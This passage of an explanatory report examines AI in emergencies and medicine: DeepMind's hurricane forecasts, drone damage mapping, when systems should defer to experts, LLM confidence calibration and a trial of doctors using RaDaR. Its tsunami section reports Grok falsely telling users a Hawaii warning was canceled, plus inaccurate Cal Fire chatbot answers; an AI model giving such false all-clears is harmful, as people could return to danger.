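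One of the three was Melissa, which struck Jamaica on October 28. Slides from NOAA, the agency that runs the National Hurricane Center, rank DeepMind's model first at forecasting the storm's path, level with or slightly ahead of the official forecast and far ahead of the other individual models. The American GFS model kept predicting that Melissa would turn out to sea, and its five-day forecasts missed by an average of more than 500 miles, according to Gizmodo's *This AI aced hurricane season in 2025*. For Erin, another of the season's strong storms, DeepMind's model had the best forecasts of both path and intensity for the first three days (Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025)).

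The most likely explanation is that the model's training data included similar storms, even though such storms are rare. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the model was trained on past global weather and 45 years of records of tropical cyclones worldwide. Those years include many Category 5 storms, whereas the FourCastNet models that failed had been trained without any strong cyclones. DeepMind's engineers had also worked closely with scientists at the hurricane center, according to Michigan Public (2025).

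AI models also predict a storm's path more easily than its intensity, as was the case with FourCastNet. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the European AI model predicted paths about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than assuming typical values for past storms. Its accuracy on paths was therefore a poor guide to whether its intensity forecasts could be trusted.

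Average scores also don't show how well DeepMind predicts rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, which accounted for about 10% of forecasts. Suppose one model's errors are 2 knots smaller than another's in 90% of forecasts but 15 knots larger in the 10% that involve rapid intensification. Its average error would still be 0.3 knots smaller, even though it was much worse when people most needed a warning.

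Cangialosi and colleagues found that human forecasters detected more cases of rapid intensification than the models did from 2023 to 2025. However, they don't name DeepMind's model in that comparison, and it was in use for only the last of the three years. Human forecasters also tend to underestimate how strong storms will become. In 2025, the official five-day forecasts of wind speeds in Atlantic storms were 8.8 knots too low on average.

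### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. Through September 6, its five-day path forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to preliminary figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, gave to Local 10. Its intensity forecasts were as accurate as those of the human forecasters. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a program that combines several models and corrects each for its usual errors.

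In October, conventional models first forecast Hurricane Isaias to head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late. The newer AI ensembles from the same two weather services also predicted the path better than their physics-based counterparts.

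These differences matter because a town that prepared for a later landfall farther west could have run out of time to evacuate. But Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the evidence for that year comes largely from the Pacific, where a very strong El Niño produced an unusually busy season.

Emergency managers need forecasts that are stable as well as accurate. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average path error, but its forecasts jumped back and forth from one run to the next. The official forecast moved gradually eastward, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right path sooner. Forecasters at the center deliberately give up some accuracy to avoid sudden reversals, because an official who orders an evacuation based on one forecast can't easily undo it when the next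 one changes. Human forecasters are useful for this even when the model is better on average, although a program that smoothed the model's successive forecasts might do some of it too.

### Mapping damage with drones

After a hurricane, emergency managers need to know which buildings are damaged, but drones can collect more images than anyone has time to examine. At recent disasters, drone teams delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe what they believe was the first AI system to assess building damage from drone images during an actual response. They used it in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024.

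Software first stitches the drone's photographs into one map. The system then lays outlines of known buildings over the map and gives each building a damage grade. The researchers had trained it on 17,624 labeled buildings from six disasters and tested it on 4,092 buildings from four others. Its F1 scores for the five damage grades averaged 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guesses. That is far from reliable, and people checked all its results by hand before sending them to emergency managers.

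The system processed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. A person working from images would have needed 70 to 100 hours, based on the 10 to 15 minutes per building that Sun, Yu and colleagues cite. This comparison overstates the time saved because it leaves out the time spent checking. It also leaves out the wait for the images, which was the biggest delay.

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions* that they waited about a day after hearing that a flight had produced images before they could run the system on them. The field teams had poor internet connections and more urgent uses for them. During Helene, someone carried a finished map to the emergency managers by hand, so the system couldn't process it until the teams had gone home. When Pennsylvania asked for help with floods caused by Debby's remnants, the researchers had to download 456 gigabytes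 of aerial photographs through a web browser. A model that took five times as long to run would hardly have delayed the officials' answer.

The poor connections also caused the worst failure. The field team reduced the resolution of its images of Dekle Beach, a coastal community in Florida, to send them more quickly. Each pixel then covered about 25 centimeters, compared with less than 2 centimeters in another map from the same hurricane, which made the images much coarser than those in the system's training data. The researchers judged the damage grades invalid and didn't pass them on.

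They received the full-resolution images after the field teams had left. When they reran the system with these images, 82.6% of the buildings got a different grade. The building outlines were also misaligned with the images, and correcting them by hand changed 39.1% of the grades. The sample was small, since these percentages match 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines they corrected. Nobody checked the grades on the ground, so we can't tell which ones were wrong. But if two maps disagree about 38 buildings, at least one must be wrong about 19 or more.

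The 415 buildings appear to include those at Dekle Beach, so that figure probably counts some buildings whose grades nobody used. The people running the system knew enough to recognize the bad input. A county using the system without them might have received a complete map that looked normal.

Even good results were of little use in the wrong format. The researchers first supplied files for mapping software. Only one specialist at the Debby operations center could use them, and that person was soon overloaded. For Helene, the researchers added plain lists of damaged buildings with street addresses.

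A related system marked damaged roads after the same two hurricanes. It covered about three square miles in five minutes on a desktop computer, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025). Responders immediately inspected roads the system marked as damaged but largely ignored those it marked as clear. They found false alarms much easier to tolerate than missed damage, because they could rule out a false alarm with a quick look, whereas a blocked road marked as clear might go unnoticed until a vehicle reached it.

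After the hurricanes, the researchers trained 91 people from 57 agencies to use the building system. They were surprised that participants had little interest in its accuracy and asked only one question about it. Most wanted to know whether the results would fit into their existing work. Of the 21 who completed a survey, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 answered "maybe" and one answered "no".

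### A tsunami warning that nobody had canceled

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast sent a tsunami toward Hawaii. Hawaiian authorities issued a warning at 2:43 p.m. That evening, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users that officials had canceled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that Hawaii was safe. The warning stayed active until after 10:30 p.m., and the first waves arrived in the evening, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

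At 9:50 p.m., officials were still telling people to stay away from the coast, although the waves had been smaller than scientific models predicted (Hawaii Tourism Authority, *Tsunami Update #1*, 2025). The state's final all-clear is dated the next day (Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency, *All Clear*, 2025). The tsunami caused no major damage, and there is no report that anyone was hurt by believing Grok. With larger waves, a person who returned to the beach that evening could have died. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) also describes the false cancellation, along with AI-generated videos of giant waves that drew millions of views.

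Users complained about Google's AI summaries too, though the evidence is weaker. One critic had added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear, so people searching normally may not have seen the same text. Google replied that its search updates quickly and now showed a dedicated alert for the tsunami.

Errors like these can arise because a chatbot answers questions about current events by searching for relevant pages or posts and writing one answer from what it finds. In an emergency, a page that was right an hour ago may now be wrong, and it stays online beside newer ones. Officials may also use almost identical wording to cancel a warning for one coast and keep it in force for another. If the chatbot mixes up these sources or picks the wrong one, its answer reads as smoothly as a correct one, and the user doesn't see that the sources disagreed or how old they were.

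Nobody has established that this happened to Grok. It did cite sources incorrectly, and its opposite answers within four minutes suggest that the result depended on how a user asked or what the search happened to find.

California's state firefighting agency, Cal Fire, has a chatbot with similar problems. Reporters found that it gave inaccurate figures for how much of a wildfire was contained and couldn't tell people about evacuation orders (The Markup's *California’s fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025)). Some of the containment figures were almost a week old, according to R Street Institute's *Cal Fire’s ‘innovation theater’ creates a chatbot safety risk*. The chatbot also listed different evacuation supplies when the reporters slightly reworded the question. It often answered questions about evacuation orders with "I'm not sure", which is better than a false answer, but people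 near a fire also need to know where to find the right one.

The false information can also reach the public through an official. In October 2026, as Isaias threatened the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where a jet of very strong wind might strike. A meteorologist saw that the graphic was wrong and alerted an expert at the University of Alabama, Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*. The manager had wanted residents to take the risk seriously. Residents had no reason to doubt a graphic from their own county, and a human had already approved it. Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that many probably use it anyway.

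Better official information would help both chatbots and people. In Bittle (2026), *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, the disaster researcher Amber Silver explains that victims need facts urgently but have almost no way to get reliable ones. Emergency managers also tend to write alerts in jargon and leave out things they assume the public knows, so an AI system that only rewrote verified alerts in plain language could be useful. Rewriting an alert would be much safer than determining whether it is still in force.

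Officials also make serious mistakes without AI. In late 2026, Washington State's emergency agency took the blame for a false tsunami siren that sent frightened residents fleeing (OPB, *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren*, 2026). A false alarm is less likely to kill people than a false all-clear, but it may make residents slower to leave next time.

### Why real use is hard to judge

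Nobody knows how often Grok was wrong about the tsunami. Users posted screenshots of its mistakes, but few people would bother to post a correct answer, and X has not published a count of either. The Alabama graphic doesn't show how often chatbots get warnings wrong either, because newspapers would not have reported accurate warnings that chatbots helped other counties write that month.

The hurricane scores avoid this problem because the center counts every forecast, including those for weak storms far out at sea. Several models also predict the same storm, so comparing their accuracy doesn't require a control group. The scores take time because the center checks forecasts against a reconstruction of each storm that it completes afterward. Its report on the 2025 season came out at the end of March 2026.

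A more accurate forecast is only useful if it changes what people do. To find out whether DeepMind's forecasts saved lives during Isaias, researchers would need to know what officials and residents would have done without them. Similarly, a rise or fall in deaths after Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts wouldn't show whether that decision was right, because patients, treatments and staffing were all changing at once.

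Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no meaningful measurements yet of how their damage-mapping system affected the response. Repairs and demolition soon destroy the evidence needed to check the system's damage grades. Agencies could at least save every result with the time and the images used to produce it. They could also inspect a random sample of buildings within a few days, including some that the system marked as undamaged.

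## When a system should hand a decision to a human expert

The argument for passing doubtful cases to a human expert has four premises:

1. The system makes more mistakes on unusual cases than on ordinary ones.
2. It can tell which cases those are.
3. An expert would do better on them.
4. The expert can answer before the delay does more harm than the system's mistake would.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that systems make more mistakes on unusual cases, with exceptions such as DeepMind's success in forecasting the strong hurricanes of 2025. But a high error rate alone doesn't justify deferring to an expert, who may find the same case just as hard. A system can also be right to defer an ordinary case if an expert who would do better is available.

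### Comparing the expected losses

The oldest version of the decision rule does not account for the expert. It lets a system decline to answer for a fixed penalty, a "reject option" that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace to work Chow published in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% confident.

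The person who decides the cases a system declines also makes mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for declining a case with the expected loss from the human's decision, and called the approach learning to defer. They give the example of a system that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, patients are better off when the system answers, even when its confidence is low. The two approaches agree only when the human's expected loss is the same for every case.

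Mozannar and Sontag also allow for the cost of consulting the expert, which can include the cost of waiting. The system should then defer if:

system's expected loss > expert's expected loss + cost of consulting + cost of waiting

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100 units, whoever makes it. For a certain kind of case, the system is wrong 30% of the time and the expert 20%. Consulting the expert adds a loss of 2 units, and each hour of waiting adds 5. The expected loss is 30 if the system decides and 20 + 2 + 5t if the expert decides after t hours, so deferring lowers the expected loss only if the expert answers in less than 1.6 hours.

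The table shows how the longest worthwhile wait depends on the expert's accuracy and the cost of delay, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Expert's error rate | Waiting costs 5 an hour | Waiting costs 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 hours 36 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 20% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 25% | 36 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 28% or more | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

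In practice the system has to use an estimate of its own error rate. If it estimates 10% when the true rate is 30%, it compares an expected loss of 10 for keeping the case with at least 22 for handing it over, and wrongly keeps it. If it instead estimates 30% when the true rate is 10%, it hands over a case it should keep, which wastes the expert's time and results in an expected loss of at least 22 instead of 10.

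A system can make this kind of mistake even if its confidence is right on average. Suppose it gets 70 of 900 ordinary patients wrong and 30 of 100 unusual ones. If it reports 90% confidence for every patient, its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But it would not defer any of the unusual patients to an expert, even though it gets 30% of them wrong.

### Learning where the expert does better

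Mozannar and Sontag's method trains a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. If there is no penalty for consulting the expert, the ideal rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Training the two together lets the classifier specialize. In one of their hypothetical examples, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups, and the classifier is too simple to learn both. Leaving the larger group to the expert lets the classifier concentrate on the smaller one instead of doing badly on both.

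The method learns from past cases for which developers have both the right answer and the expert's answer. For a rare disease, both are scarce. Even if a hospital obtained all 60 published cases of Kyra's disease, it wouldn't know how often its own neurologist would have recognized them. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling could show how well a typical doctor does, but not whether the doctor on duty is better or worse.

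Experts' performance also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so the share of women without cancer whom they wrongly flagged rose from about 17% to 28%. In the example above, a similar rise in the expert's error rate, from 20% to 28%, would make deferral pointless even if the expert answered at once.

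Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts how often it defers. It did better than a system that didn't account for changes over time, though the experts in the tests were simulated. It also needs feedback on whether the expert was right, which can take years to arrive for a rare disease.

Learned deferral can also go wrong in ways its designers don't expect. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two such methods with five that defer when a measure of uncertainty passes a threshold, using 101,442 photographs of the inside of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. One learned method mostly deferred photographs of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise, it tended to defer cases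 it would have got right.

SWAG, the best of the uncertainty-based methods, estimates uncertainty by running many slightly different versions of a model and measuring how much their answers vary. It still worked on the noisy photographs. But on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data, all the models classified so badly that the researchers saw no point in testing deferral.

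### Asking a system how sure it is

The simplest way to estimate an LLM's uncertainty is to ask for a confidence score. In the Boston study of unsolved cases, o3 Deep Research gave scores that were informative on the previously solved cases. OpenAI reports that the mean minimum score was 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for wrong or unknown ones. (The minimum is presumably the lower of the scores from the model's two runs on each case.)

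These scores were not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right. The averages also don't show how much the scores for right and wrong answers overlap. A few very confident mistakes would hardly raise the average for wrong answers, but a deferral rule based on the scores would fail to send those cases to an expert. The team had also used the solved cases to refine the model's instructions, so the scores may be less informative for unsolved cases.

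This would be hard to check from the new diagnoses because the reviewers could see the scores. They may have looked harder at high-scoring candidates, which would make correct candidates with low scores more likely to remain unconfirmed.

Exam questions allow a more direct check of calibration. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six LLMs 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. They grouped the answers by stated confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps.

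| LLM | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but had the second-largest calibration gap. Averaged over the models, the gap ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of that range may be due to chance, because each specialty had only 100 questions. Still, a single confidence threshold for all of a hospital's departments might work in dermatology and fail elsewhere.

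### When the right answer is missing

When a system meets a disease nobody has described, every answer it knows is wrong. An ordinary multiple-choice test doesn't cover this situation, because one of the options is always right. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, simulated it by removing the right answer from 500 medical questions and replacing it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows how often each LLM chose that option, and how often it gave a wrong answer with high confidence (above about 80%).

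| LLM | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 rarely abstained, but its confidence was lower when the answer was missing. Its confidence averaged 81% on the original questions, close to its accuracy of 83%, and 69% on the altered ones. More than three quarters of its wrong answers on the altered questions had a confidence below 80%. A hospital that referred every answer below that level to an expert would catch far more of these errors than one that relied on GPT-5 to abstain. But it would probably also refer many correct answers, since GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 81%.

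The test may exaggerate the problem. Only the right option was removed from the questions, and all the other information remained, so a model might reasonably have picked the best remaining option. The team also added a warning that some details might be missing to the original questions, and treated the models' steady confidence as a failure. But no details were missing, so the models had little reason to become less confident.

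Training can make models much better at recognizing uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, further training raised the best existing LLM's accuracy at recognizing uncertain diagnoses in hospital records from 5.7% to 65.8%. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a model that answers questions about medical images made fewer wrong recommendations after calibration training because it abstained more often when uncertain. An explicit option to abstain may also help a little. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that most models became less certain when given one. It is less clear whether these methods would help with a disease that the extra training didn't cover.

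### Rare conditions that look like safe cases

Low confidence is most useful for finding ambiguous cases, such as a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases equally well, and less useful for finding a rare disease that looks like a common one. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested systems that use intensive-care records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions a patient has. For the main system, MedFuse, confidence and accuracy differed by only about 2 percentage points on average.

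Setting aside MedFuse's most uncertain predictions, which is meant to make the rest more reliable, lowered its average AUROC from 0.739 to 0.705. AUROC is the probability that a system ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). The results were worst for the less common conditions. One likely reason is that a model trained on few patients with a condition assigns nearly everyone a low risk of it. If it assigns a 2% risk to a patient who has the condition, the prediction counts as very certain, so the system keeps the case and misses the diagnosis.

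The researchers also report a gap of 49 points between confidence and accuracy for patients with the conditions, but this figure is easy to misread. If 5% of patients have a condition and a model gives everybody a 5% risk, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet it looks 95 points off when we count only the patients who have the condition. The fall in AUROC is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because setting cases aside can leave very few patients with a condition among the rest. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764, but the gains varied greatly between conditions.

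### Unanimous and wrong

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to ask a system the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This can reveal random guessing but not a mistake the system makes every time. According to *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, even the best models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident by this measure on problems they often got wrong.

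In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small LLM with 8 billion parameters answer each question eight times. On a standard set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models would probably do better, but agreement was less reliable on the harder questions, where users would most want a warning.

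Their system, ProbeGuard, checks whether the eight explanations support one another, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may invent a different reason each time. It also searches for evidence against the answer and repeats the question with that evidence included. Wrong answers then changed 14.0 to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3 to 5.5% for right ones.

ProbeGuard kept about 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. At those rates, applying it to all 746 unanimous answers would refer about 333 questions to an expert and catch about 63 of the 100 errors, or roughly five referrals per error caught. That referral rate might be reasonable in a quiet clinic but not during an epidemic.

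Consulting several systems helps only if they make different mistakes. The AI weather models described earlier tended to miss the same record-breaking events, and those trained without strong cyclones all underestimated Hurricane Lee.

### A 90% guarantee that misses every rare patient

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee of how often the list includes the right answer. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, describe the standard method. For diagnosis, it would work as follows:

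1. Developers set aside patients with known diagnoses whom they haven't used for training.
2. They record the probability that the system gives to each patient's true disease.
3. They find the cutoff that 90% of these probabilities reach, with a small adjustment for the number of patients.
4. For a new patient, the system lists every disease whose probability reaches the cutoff.

If new patients come from the same population, their lists will include the right disease at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a bad model, though its lists will be longer. A hospital could refer patients with long lists to an expert.

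But the guarantee covers patients as a whole, not each disease. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a certain rare disease. If the lists include the right disease for 900 of the other 980 patients and for none of the 20, the system still meets its 90% guarantee. The missed patients may also have short lists, because their symptoms look like a clear case of a common disease. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) notes that standard methods tend to cover common categories more often than necessary and rare ones not often enough.

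One remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each disease. For a 90% guarantee, this takes at least nine set-aside patients with the disease. With eight or fewer, the guarantee holds only if the disease is on every patient's list. The 6,401 cases used to test DeepRare cover 2,919 diseases, so at most 711 diseases can have nine cases each. If a hospital used those cases to set the cutoffs, every patient's list would contain at least 2,208 diseases. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) warns that even when a disease has enough cases to set a cutoff, the cutoff can be very imprecise if the cases are few.

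As a compromise, Ding and colleagues propose dividing each disease's probability by how common the disease is before applying the cutoff. In the earlier example of a symptom pattern that fits both a rare disease and one 100 times as common, a good model would give the rare disease a 47% chance and the common one 53%. After the division, the rare disease scores about 90 times as high as the common one, so it goes on the list first.

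If the probabilities are accurate, this gives the best possible coverage averaged over diseases instead of patients for lists of a given average length. The system could still miss some diseases every time. Patients with common diseases would also have more rare ones on their lists, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

All these guarantees, including ProbeGuard's, depend on new cases resembling the set-aside ones. When a new virus arrives, the 90% figure may no longer hold, and the method would not show this until confirmed diagnoses came back.

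### When conditions change

Developers can also check whether a new case resembles the training data. An AI model turns each input into a long list of numbers, and a detector can measure how far that list is from the lists for the training cases. If the distance is too large, the system passes the case to a human.

A detector that flags unusual inputs can catch a blurred photograph or a scan from an unfamiliar machine. It misses concept drift, because the inputs look the same as before, and it misses patients whose rare disease resembles a common one. If the training data include only a few patients with a disease, the detector may also flag new patients with that disease whom the system would have diagnosed correctly.

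Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on tasks such as identifying land cover, using both clear images and images with simulated clouds, motion blur or sensor noise. On clear images, the models' confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. As the images got worse, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers helped less, and eventually not at all. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, and the models were still overconfident. Damage-mapping systems may well have to work with cloudy images after a hurricane, though the tests didn't use disaster images.

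The usual corrections did little. One common method rescales a model's confidence to match its accuracy on clear images. Under moderately heavy cloud, the gap between confidence and accuracy for models trained on satellite or aerial images averaged 40.0 points without this correction and 40.3 with it. Combining several models narrowed the gap somewhat. A more elaborate method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

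Lehmann and colleagues think detectors based on a model's internal numbers are more promising than its stated confidence. But their results also suggest that such a detector might register little change in a model that had become unreliable. When the images got worse, the internal numbers changed less in the models trained on satellite or aerial images than in the other models, although they lost just as much useful information.

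In some tests, a system's uncertainty still helps identify its errors after its accuracy has collapsed. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested a system that outlines regions in images. With strong blur and noise, its accuracy score fell by 75%, while the score for how well its uncertainty identified errors fell by only 14%, from 0.765 to 0.655. But chance is 0.5 on that scale, so the uncertainty signal had lost about 40% of its useful range. Deferring the most uncertain parts of the images didn't help much, since most of the remaining parts were wrong too.

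In such conditions, deciding whether to use the system at all makes more sense than deferring case by case. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that models became "over-confidently wrong" as conditions changed, and recommends pairing deferral with safeguards such as a check for distribution shift.

Checking a small random sample of cases may be enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy. If a system is normally right 80% of the time, chance alone would make it get 10 or more of 20 cases wrong less than once in 300 times. This check works for damaged buildings, which a team can inspect the same day, but not for rare diseases that take years to confirm.

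### Experts who are far away, busy or also wrong

When a system recognizes a case it is likely to get wrong, there may be nobody nearby who would do better, since most rare diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. Even specialists can't know them all. Alan Beggs of the Manton Center says in OpenAI's account that he and his colleagues can't keep 8,000 diseases in their heads.

But an expert doesn't always need to know the disease in advance. The Boston reviewers could judge the evidence for a gene that the model had suggested, which is often easier than thinking of it themselves. They could also work from records, so the patient didn't have to live nearby. But they had limited time, which Catherine Brownstein calls the bottleneck. A center that accepted every doubtful case from many hospitals would soon have a long queue.

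Deferral can make the decision worse if the only person available is a general doctor. DeepRare outscored even experienced specialists on the same coded symptoms, and the less experienced physicians in the RaDaR trial got few cases right unaided. Under the decision rule, a system that is more likely to be right than the available doctor should usually not defer.

But the doctor can also examine the patient, and Mozannar and Sontag point out that an expert who has information the system lacks may do better even when the system makes perfect use of its own data. In practice, the doctor can usually see the system's suggestions too, whereas the basic theory assumes that either the system or the expert decides alone.

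Deferring only part of a decision can also make sense. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, DeepMind's model predicted where most storms would go three days ahead better than human forecasters did, but the forecasters were better at predicting how strong the storms would be. A weather service could have combined the model's path forecasts with its own staff's wind speed forecasts.

In a mass emergency, the number of doubtful cases rises just as experts become scarce. Suppose a system refers 200 cases at once to five experts, who each need 15 minutes per case. Together they can answer 20 an hour, so the last answer arrives after ten hours. If deferral is worthwhile only for answers within 1.6 hours, as in the example above, it helps with 32 cases and makes the outcome worse for the other 168. The system should defer only the 32 cases where the experts' advantage is greatest and decide the rest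 itself. A confidence threshold that developers chose on a normal day can't do this because it doesn't account for the queue.

Human experts can also fail in new situations. No doctor had experience with COVID-19 when it appeared, and human forecasters made larger errors than usual in predicting storm strength during the difficult 2025 Atlantic season.

People may still be better at noticing that a system no longer fits the situation. The nurses in Michigan noticed this with the sepsis alerts, and the drone researchers with the coarse images of Dekle Beach. Both groups used information that the system could not take into account. This is a reason to make somebody responsible for monitoring the whole system, even when no expert has time to review individual cases.

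### Alternatives to asking an expert

A system can also defer to another method. A physics-based weather model makes different mistakes from an AI model, and its forecast is often already available, so switching to it takes little time. Knowing when to switch is harder. It would be safer for a weather service to look more closely whenever either kind of model predicts something extreme than to wait for the AI model to predict a record, because the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones never predicted one. The service would also have to keep comparing the two kinds of model, because newer AI models have overtaken physics-based ones on some measures of record heat.

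One more test may be more useful than a second opinion. Suppose a test in the earlier example adds 5 units of loss, takes an hour and reduces the system's error rate from 30% to 12%. The expected loss is then 22 (12 from errors, 5 from the test and 5 from the delay), compared with 27 for an expert who takes the same hour and 30 for deciding at once. Real gains can be larger. RaDaR had a 28-point advantage on case reports that included test results. A test can also settle a question when an expert could only give an opinion, as further genome sequencing did after o3 suggested that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing.

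Sometimes the best choice is an action that works reasonably well whatever happens. In this invented example, a town doesn't know whether a river will cause a minor flood or a record one. The numbers are the losses for each combination of action and flood, including the cost of the action.

| Action | Minor flood | Record flood |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Evacuate low-lying streets and alert everybody else | 10 | 20 |
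| Evacuate the whole town | 30 | 30 |

Evacuating the low-lying streets is always better than evacuating the whole town, and it is better than waiting if the chance of a record flood is above about 11%. Officials should make the same choice whether that chance is 30% or 60%, so a badly calibrated forecast may still lead to the right decision. But a forecast of 5% would lead them to wait, and if the true chance were 40%, their expected loss would be 40, compared with 14 if they had evacuated the low-lying streets.

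Acting early in this way also makes it safer to take the time to consult an expert. Once the people most at risk have left, a hydrologist can spend an hour checking the forecast for the rest of the town.

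## Trials of professionals deciding with AI help

When an AI system suggests a diagnosis, a doctor usually makes the final decision, just as a dispatcher decides how to respond to an alert during an emergency call. Patients and callers are affected by how well the person and the system perform together, which can't be worked out from their separate scores. A doctor may reject the system's correct suggestions, accept its wrong ones, or combine its suggestions with their own judgment and do better than either would alone. Researchers can measure this joint performance by giving AI help to some professionals and not to others.

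### Doctors using RaDaR

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals for a randomized trial of RaDaR. The physicians worked in internal medicine, pediatrics or neurology, and 76 completed the trial. Each received five written cases from their own field, based on real patients with confirmed rare diseases. Each case ended before the diagnosis or any test that would have established it.

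The doctors first diagnosed the cases from their own knowledge. They then retried them, either with internet search alone or with search and RaDaR. The search-only group was told not to use any LLM.

| | Search only (40 doctors) | Search and RaDaR (36 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Right diagnosis with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
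| Wrong diagnoses that doctors gave with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

When both groups had help, the RaDaR group was more accurate than the search group by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32). The comparison with search matters because search alone more than doubled the other group's accuracy. Comparing the RaDaR doctors only with their own unaided answers would have suggested a gain of 36 points.

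Eight doctors dropped out. If the groups started equal in size, six of the eight were in the RaDaR group, which could have biased the result. But even if those six had got every case wrong and the two from the search group had got every case right, the RaDaR group would still have led by about 42% to 31%.

The doctors using RaDaR still missed half the diagnoses, even though the reviewers also accepted closely related diseases as correct. Chen and colleagues don't give RaDaR's own score on the 50 trial cases, so it isn't clear whether the doctors did better or worse than RaDaR would have alone. RaDaR's top-5 accuracy of 66.9% on a larger set of records from the same hospital isn't directly comparable.

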